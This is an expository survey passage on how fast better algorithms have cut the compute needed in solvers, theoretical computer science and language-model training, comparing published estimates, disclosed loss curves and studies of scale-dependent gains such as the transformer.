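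Comparisons over other periods give smaller factors. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes two. In a review, Robert Bixby, who developed two of the leading commercial solvers, found that algorithms had contributed as much as hardware to progress on large linear programs between 1985 and 1995. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from 2020 with those from about 2001, and put the hardware gain at about 20-fold and the software gain at about ninefold for linear programming and 50-fold for integer programming. On a log scale, software's share of the total gain is 42% for linear programming and 57% for integer programming.

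The results behind Koch's averages vary widely, and the averages leave out problems that the old solvers couldn't finish in a reasonable time. Modern solvers can finish some of these in seconds. As in chess, the old program has no meaningful speed on the hardest tasks, so the measured factor covers only progress on tasks that both programs can do.

### Wider surveys

Integer programming may not be typical, since people study its progress partly because it has been so rapid. Grace pointed this out in 2013 in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which covered SAT, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, integer programming and machine learning. Overall, she estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as those from hardware.

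The rates behind that estimate differ widely. SAT solvers in competitions improved by 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem, while some integer programming solvers roughly doubled in speed each year. Over 20 years, SAT solvers would become 3 to 16 times faster at those rates, and the integer programming solvers about a million times faster. Chess engines gained about 50 Elo points a year, perhaps half of that from hardware. Grace warned that the results would look too good in areas where she could choose problems only after seeing which had improved, such as physics simulations.

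Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson reduced this kind of selection in 2021 by starting from textbooks. They listed 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for one problem such as sorting or multiplying matrices, and traced the best known method in each family over the decades. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that they changed what people could use them for.

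Sherry and Thompson also found that 30% of algorithm families had improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items, and 43% had on problems with a billion. Better methods usually reduce how quickly the work grows with the size of the input, so they save more on larger inputs. Faster computers make larger inputs practical, which makes the better methods more valuable.

This survey compared the number of steps that theory predicts, whereas the swaps in chess and SAT involved running programs. Such predictions usually leave out constant factors. An algorithm that takes 1,000 × n steps counts as better than one that takes n², although it is slower whenever n is below 1,000. Leaving out these factors is often harmless for sorting or matrix multiplication, but it decides the comparison for some of the results that AI systems found in the autumn of 2026.

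### Faster in theory

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms courses takes about n² steps for n numbers. For decades nobody improved on the exponent of 2. Researchers assumed that nobody could, and used that assumption as evidence that many other problems were hard as well. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved it with an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps. They also disproved the corresponding assumption for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, by reducing the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

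Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. It works roughly like this:

1. Known conversions turn 3SUM and APSP into a question about networks: for certain pairs of points, is there a third point connected to both?
2. The answers are entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Only some of the entries are needed.
3. A program could calculate those entries one at a time, or use fast matrix multiplication to calculate all of them. Both are too slow.
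4. Claude's algorithm starts from a method for the whole product that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and leaves out the operations that affect only unwanted entries.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried the same approach with a different multiplication method and failed. Coppersmith's happened to have the right structure. As with Wang's theorem prover, much of the mathematics had been available for decades before anyone used it this way. But Wang's program cut minutes to seconds, and this one would save almost nothing. For a list of a billion numbers,

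n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

so the new algorithm takes about 1.6% fewer steps, before counting constant factors. To halve the number of steps, the list would need 2^1,250 numbers, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. For APSP on a network of a million points, the saving is 0.7%. Earlier researchers had also sped up both textbook methods by factors that grow very slowly with n, and at practical sizes those factors are worth more than 1.6%.

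The theoretical gain is still real. Researchers had already shown how to convert dozens of other problems into this one, so a single algorithm made all of them faster to solve, whereas a rule for ordering chess moves helps only with chess and similar games. Now that the exponent is known to be below 2, others may lower it further.

The gap between theory and practice is even wider for SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that the time needed for 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three parts, must grow exponentially with the number of variables n. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, that also counts how many solutions a formula has. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the time it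 needs is at most about

2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n))

where c is a constant. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so the saving depends on how far the fraction (log log n)/√(log n) falls below 1. With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, it is 4.3/4.5, or 0.97. Even if c were only 1, the exponent would shrink by just 3%, and c is much larger than that.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best existing ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original version needed about 2^33,858 clauses. With Claude's help, Majdoddin reduced this to about 2^420 within days of the algorithm's release. A computer still couldn't store a formula that large, even if every atom in the universe held one clause. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate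 fell from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion). OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger inputs.

Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of algorithms, including Anthropic's, can't gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so a practical version would need a new idea rather than better constants.

Even the theory of which problems are hard has changed less than the refutation might suggest. Brunner and colleagues showed that many results based on the old hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker assumption from 1990. That assumption is that the exponent can't shrink from n to a lower power such as n^0.99, and the new algorithms are consistent with it.

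SAT solvers, by contrast, improved in practice without any comparable breakthrough in worst-case theory. On the old Pentium, solvers from 1999 solved 53 problems, while those from 2019 solved 94. The newer solvers exploit patterns in the formulas that people want to solve, and theorists still can't fully explain why that works so well. A survey that measured only theoretical step counts would miss most of this progress and would record the October result as a great leap.

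Linear programming shows the same contrast. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm that is strongly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps is manageable and doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Mathematicians had looked for one for decades. But commercial solvers store nearly all their numbers at a fixed length of about 16 digits, so their users rarely face the growth in steps from longer numbers that the new algorithm rules out.

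## How fast do better algorithms cut the compute that modern AI needs?

No theorem gives the number of steps a neural network needs to learn to recognise a dog or finish a sentence, so researchers have to measure how much compute better methods save. Epoch AI surveyed the published estimates and found that they range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Over ten years, the lowest estimate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.6, and the highest by a factor of about 6 × 10^24. Some of the spread is noise, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers hold fixed and what they count.

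### Retraining to an old score

The most direct approach, similar to the chess experiments, is to choose a level of performance and measure how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time.

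Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later designs from scratch and noted when each one matched that score. They calculated the compute as

FLOP per image × images per pass × number of passes through the data

By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and did half as much calculation in each. On average, the compute needed fell 1.7-fold a year, halving every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

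This method needs no theory of how ability depends on compute, because every network reaches the same score. Its results still depend on how the networks are trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown changed how the later networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) fell over time, from sudden drops to a smooth decline. This often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing the networks' final accuracy.

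The choice of target can matter even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed that the estimated halving time can differ tenfold between an easy target, such as AlexNet's score, and one close to the best recent networks. An old target also can't measure new abilities, just as a comparison with Fritz in 1995 can't measure chess at the level of 2015. Hernandez and Brown thought new abilities were probably a larger part of progress than the compute savings they had measured.

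For language models, the 700-fold saving in matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 is also measured at a fixed level of performance. It works out to about 2.5-fold a year.

### Adding time to a scaling law

Retraining hundreds of language models would be very expensive, so Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues relied mostly on results that other researchers had already published. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* they started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on:

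L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data were, because text is partly unpredictable. The next two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. The constants are a, b, α and β. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

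This formula describes a single generation of methods. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective values that grow with the year Y, counted from a base year Y₀:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

L = E + a/(N_eff)^α + b/(D_eff)^β

A later model counts as having more parameters and data than it really has. A regression finds the constants and growth rates that best fit the recorded losses. Roughly, if two models have the same number of parameters and amount of data but the newer one has a lower loss, the regression attributes the difference to the year.

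Compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of data (D). If better algorithms increase effective parameters and effective data at continuous annual rates g_N and g_D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g_N + g_D) each year on the same hardware. For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12, they grow by factors of 2 and 4 over 24 months. Effective compute then grows eightfold over that period, doubling every 8 months.

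The real answer was close to this. Ho and colleagues found 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with enough information to use, and dropped about 50 of them so that no paper supplied more than three. All had been tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The preferred version of the formula gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months:

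2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3

The common statement that algorithms improve about threefold a year comes from this estimate. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula. Pooling the ten best barely changed the central estimate, but it widened the interval for how long the required compute takes to halve to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which is equivalent to a yearly improvement of between 256-fold and 1.6-fold.

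At the central rate, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while the compute used in large training runs grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of the combined gain and compute for 58%. No pair of models in the data shows a saving close to 22,000 times, because hardly anyone in 2014 would have trained a huge model with the methods of the time.

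The threefold figure is now mostly of historical interest. It covers progress only up to 2023, and only in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much of their effort into what comes after pretraining.

### One scale for many tests

The best models score close to 100% on most benchmarks within a year or two, which makes it hard to track progress over longer periods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each benchmark. The expected score is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. This makes it possible to compare AI models that have not taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same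 method with a different scale.

Epoch AI then related ability to training compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + q

The slope k is how much extra compute helps, and q is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Epoch AI used three families of models from Meta. Each family has four models that differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in ability within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, q follows for any model whose ability and training compute are known. Among the models that set new records for ability, q rose by 0.297 a year:

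e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6-fold a year

The answer depends heavily on which family supplies the slope. The table gives the yearly saving, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Family used for k | k | Models with record ability | Models with record q |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2–10) | 8-fold (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1–10) | 4-fold (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7–50) | 30-fold (20–40) |

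If k is small, compute adds little to ability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Epoch AI was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 results but kept them because it had no strong reason to exclude them, so the overall range is 1 to 50, with a central figure of 6. For models with the best q at the time, whether or not they were the most capable, the central figure is 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

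### Why the data can't separate the two

Compute and algorithms improved together, so the same record fits very different explanations. Economists call this an identification problem. Take an invented case in which the best model each year uses ten times as much compute as the year before and scores 12 points more:

| Points gained from a tenfold increase in effective compute | Yearly saving from algorithms |
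|---|---|
| 12 | None |
| 6 | 10-fold |
| 4 | 100-fold |

Each row fits the invented record perfectly, and more years of the same pattern would not help distinguish between the rows. Researchers would need models that break the pattern, such as an enormous one that uses outdated methods. Few exist because nobody wants to pay to train them. Epoch AI's use of model families is a sensible workaround, but it means that twelve models determine k for all the others.

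Another problem with the 2024 regression is that it treats all models from the same year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that some developers have better methods than others, and that this may affect how much compute they use. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the regression attributes to compute some of the performance that came from better methods, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with poor methods use extra compute to make up for them, it overestimates algorithmic progress.

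A researcher who worked on the regression, writing for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If the factor of nine applies to the exponential rate, threefold growth a year becomes 1.13-fold.

A few comparisons partly avoid the problem because the models compared used similar amounts of training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much as GPT-3, from 2020, and does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to convert the improvement into compute, and estimated a saving of two- to fivefold a year. Distillation from a larger model may account for some of that saving.

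An Epoch AI author's personal best guess is that better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The estimate includes improvements made after pretraining, for which there is little public data.

### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that another has already demonstrated. An analysis from December 2025 compared models released between 2023 and 2025 using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of about a dozen scores, it tracked the least training compute that had been enough to reach it and fitted a line through the successive records. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

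The result holds without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two inefficient models that critics said were responsible for it. Removing them lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. Critics objected to including them because their developers were widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a great deal of compute, which would make almost any later model look like a huge improvement.

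The spread of the results is a more serious weakness. Individual lines fell by between 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year, and some joined only two or three models. Several biases also push the estimate up. Newer developers may have trained their models more closely on the kinds of questions in the benchmarks, and newer models often reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. The critics still thought catch-up was fast. The leading critic forecast a saving of about 13-fold for the following year, and the original estimate's author forecast about 20-fold.

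Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can train on the leader's outputs, copy public methods, and work towards a goal it knows is possible. The leader has none of these advantages. If an ability first took 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed to match it falls 16-fold a year, it takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^23 after two. These figures are useful for estimating how soon a dangerous ability will be within reach of small groups. However, they overstate how fast the leading developer could advance with a fixed amount of compute, which is the rate that matters most for takeoff speed.

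The main estimates compare as follows:

| What the estimate tracks | Period | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Compute to match GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | – |
| Pretraining loss, by regression | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ability on many benchmarks, record-setting models | Up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Compute to catch up with an earlier ability | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2–30,000 |

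The higher rates towards the bottom of the table don't by themselves show that progress sped up, because the estimates cover different things. Those near the top measure narrow tasks and leave out most of what happens after pretraining. The catch-up estimate includes what happens after pretraining, as well as any savings from distillation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

All of these estimates rely on public information, and developers usually keep the training compute of their best models secret. In late 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits to AI development based partly on this measure. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan replied with the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models.

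OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic's curve has a similar shape, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and stayed there for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225.

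Anthropic's loss figures are lower than OpenAI's, but the two can't be compared directly because loss is an average per token and the companies divide text into tokens differently. If a word contributes 1.2 to the total loss, the loss per token is 1.2 when the word is one token but 0.6 when it is two, even though the prediction is the same. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its figures.

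The same problem can arise within one company. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised the concern that the published curve may not correct for this change. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had little test data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the bend in the curve was an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted it.

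Even a perfectly measured loss curve isn't enough to determine the rate of algorithmic progress, because a company can lower its loss with better methods, a larger model or more data.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers usually put a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that have to pass tests, and the training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Pretraining loss describes the model before this stage, so two copies of a pretrained model have the same pretraining loss even if only one is then trained to solve hard problems.

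机器之心 gives figures for several OpenAI models that show how large the effect can be. The last column is Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had practically the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Kaplan used this case to argue against limits based on loss alone, since such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

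Epoch AI's formula gives a rough idea of what the missing gain is worth. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 and o3 at its highest setting has 2.51:

e^((2.51 − 1.77)/0.168) = e^4.4 ≈ 80

By this measure, going from GPT-4o to o3 improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by about 80. The figure would be 40 with the slope from LLaMA 2 and nearly 500 with the slope from LLaMA 3.1. An estimate based on pretraining loss would miss almost all of this gain. Only part of the 80-fold gain is algorithmic progress, because reinforcement learning takes compute and o3 uses far more inference compute per question than GPT-4o.

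Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved during most of that period. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

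In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. According to 机器之心, METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models was falling several times faster than before, while gains in their ability scores had not sped up as much. Loss and ability therefore have no fixed relationship, so a compute saving measured by one can't simply be treated as the saving for the other.

### Has algorithmic progress overtaken compute?

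Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been so fast in recent years that it dominated the growth in model capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar statement the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms and believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than its competitors did. McCandlish could not see the competitors' data, so his comparison is partly a guess.

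The main public evidence is Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP. Many used considerably less. Outsiders had generally assumed the models used more. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, because Anthropic said only "most".

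Outsiders also can't calculate a yearly growth rate in compute from the 10^26 FLOP upper limit alone. If a company's best model took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and 9 × 10^25 in 2026, both would be under the limit even though compute had grown ninefold. Kaplan and McCandlish know the real numbers for Anthropic, so their statements are good evidence about which factor was larger there.

Algorithms can also come to dominate because compute grows more slowly. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from 2026, puts algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. The yearly saving that such a share implies depends on how fast training runs are growing:

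| Yearly growth in training compute | Saving needed for a 60% log-share | Saving needed for an 80% log-share |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8-fold | 256-fold |
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 16-fold |

Training compute grew about fourfold a year in the period that Ho and colleagues studied. If it still grew that fast, and better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, algorithms would account for 62% of progress. If training compute now only doubles each year, algorithms would account for a majority even at the old threefold rate.

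Kaplan expected that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP for a single model. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. In 2024, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. At that ratio, a developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model would also use about 8 × 10^26 FLOP for experiments. Many of the better algorithms come from such experiments.

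## Do the algorithmic gains depend on having more compute?

Compute helps researchers find better algorithms, but it can also make existing algorithms more valuable. Alpha-beta pruning is an old example, since it saves far more work in deep chess searches than in shallow ones. If the methods behind language models behave the same way, some of the measured algorithmic progress came from larger computers rather than new ideas.

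Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined whether algorithmic gains depend on compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. In a 2026 revision, they account for a factor of 3,360, most of which comes from a single design change that helps more as models get larger.

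### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. After each token, the network updates a fixed-size set of numbers that serves as its memory of the text so far. The LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997, added learned gates that control what this memory keeps and erases. A name on the first page still has to be retained through thousands of updates to affect a prediction on the tenth. The network also can't start on one token until it has finished the one before.

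The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps every earlier token available. For each token, it calculates how relevant the others are and combines information from the most relevant ones. During training it can process all the tokens in a text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. But doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

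### Swapping out the parts

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablation experiments on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer part | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A training method that adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67-fold |
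| A better way to encode the order of words | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function (the rule for a unit's output) | 1.17-fold |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying the savings from four of the changes, each measured separately, gives a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, the modern network was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-fashioned one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Tests that change one part at a time therefore exaggerate what each part contributed.

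Replacing an LSTM with the modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Published estimates for improvements not tested in the experiments are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token), 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76-fold, about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

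### A small difference in slope

The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20 million for LSTMs, and fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = k × T^(−α)

where L is the loss, T is training compute, k is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss and 14% of the LSTM's.

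That looks like a minor difference, but it compounds. To match a transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

T^(0.093/0.067) = T^1.39

so the transformer's saving grows as T^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments it rose from 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extended to the compute that developers used in 2017, the lines give 77-fold. Old and new transformers had nearly the same slope, which suggests that the refinements made since 2017 help about equally at every size.

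Another scale-dependent gain came from compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed amount of compute between model size and data to minimize loss. For the same compute, a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as many tokens. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most extra compute to enlarge the model, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as much data. Two years later a team at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each for the same increase in compute, and trained Chinchilla this way. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, this change saves almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023.

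| Source of the gain, at 2023 compute | Saving | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions might have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in a decade.

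### How firm are the numbers?

The 3,360-fold total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI described the first version as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. If the true difference between the slopes is 25% smaller than measured, the total falls to 485-fold, and if it is 25% larger, the total rises to about 36,000-fold, even with the LSTM and transformer lines fixed at their measured values at 10^16 FLOP. The transformer and the rebalancing still supply most of the gain in either case. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

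Other evidence suggests that the estimate of the scale-dependent share is too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies, one that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and one that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20. The studies' estimates differ, but in both the saving grows with compute. If mixture-of-experts models are counted as scale-dependent, the gain from changes that help equally at every scale falls to 1.3-fold, or 3% of the logarithmic gain.

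Better data may explain much of what is left. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, judged by scores on fairly easy tests. But they think the recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, since big models tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Efficiency tests on small networks don't measure that benefit. Careful selection of data may also help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

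All these experiments concern pretraining. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, because a model must occasionally succeed at a task before training can reward success, but nobody has measured that relationship properly.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.1 at 10^18 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^24 FLOP, with the savings rising smoothly in between. A company adopts it and then multiplies its training compute by ten every year.

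| Years since adoption | Training compute | Saving over the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 FLOP | 1.1-fold |
| 2 | 10^20 FLOP | 1.7-fold |
| 4 | 10^22 FLOP | 2.6-fold |
| 6 | 10^24 FLOP | 4-fold |

Someone who compares each year's model with the old method will find that algorithms improve by 24% a year, although nobody has invented anything since the start. If the company had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have gained 10% once and nothing afterwards. Researchers who tested the new method only at that size might have dismissed the 10% as noise.

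The measured rate also depends on the baseline. In a projection by Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts transformers become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, only because compute grows. Relative to ordinary transformers, they stay twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

Forethought used the first version of the paper to compare algorithmic gains under growing and fixed compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute and 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with fixed compute.

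### What happens if compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues contrast two formulas for effective compute. The usual one, C = A × T, lets better algorithms make up for any shortage of training compute. The other is a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here a better algorithm helps only while training compute T exceeds A. Once A reaches T, effective compute stays at T² however good the algorithms become. In arbitrary units:

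| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Between the second and third rows, researchers make their algorithms ten times better. Under the second formula, this doesn't increase effective compute until compute also grows tenfold, and then effective compute jumps a hundredfold. This is the reverse of a hardware overhang, because the good algorithms exist before the machines that can use them.

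The measured slopes lie between those of the two formulas. With algorithms held constant, effective compute grows as T under the first formula and, if good algorithms are plentiful, as T² under the second. The compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer grows as T^1.39.

The historical pattern may not apply if compute is fixed, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because compute was growing and they were looking for methods that suited bigger machines. If compute had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for ways to get the most from small training runs, as some university laboratories do now. Economists call this directed technical change. The explanation is plausible but hard to test against recent history, because leading developers have rarely gone long without more compute.

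### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips might find only the smaller ones. The post was based on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a study Josephson worked on. By the study's estimates, the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts models reduce it by a factor of 7 to 11, mostly at large scale. Two refinements that help at every scale each reduce it by a factor of only about 1.7.

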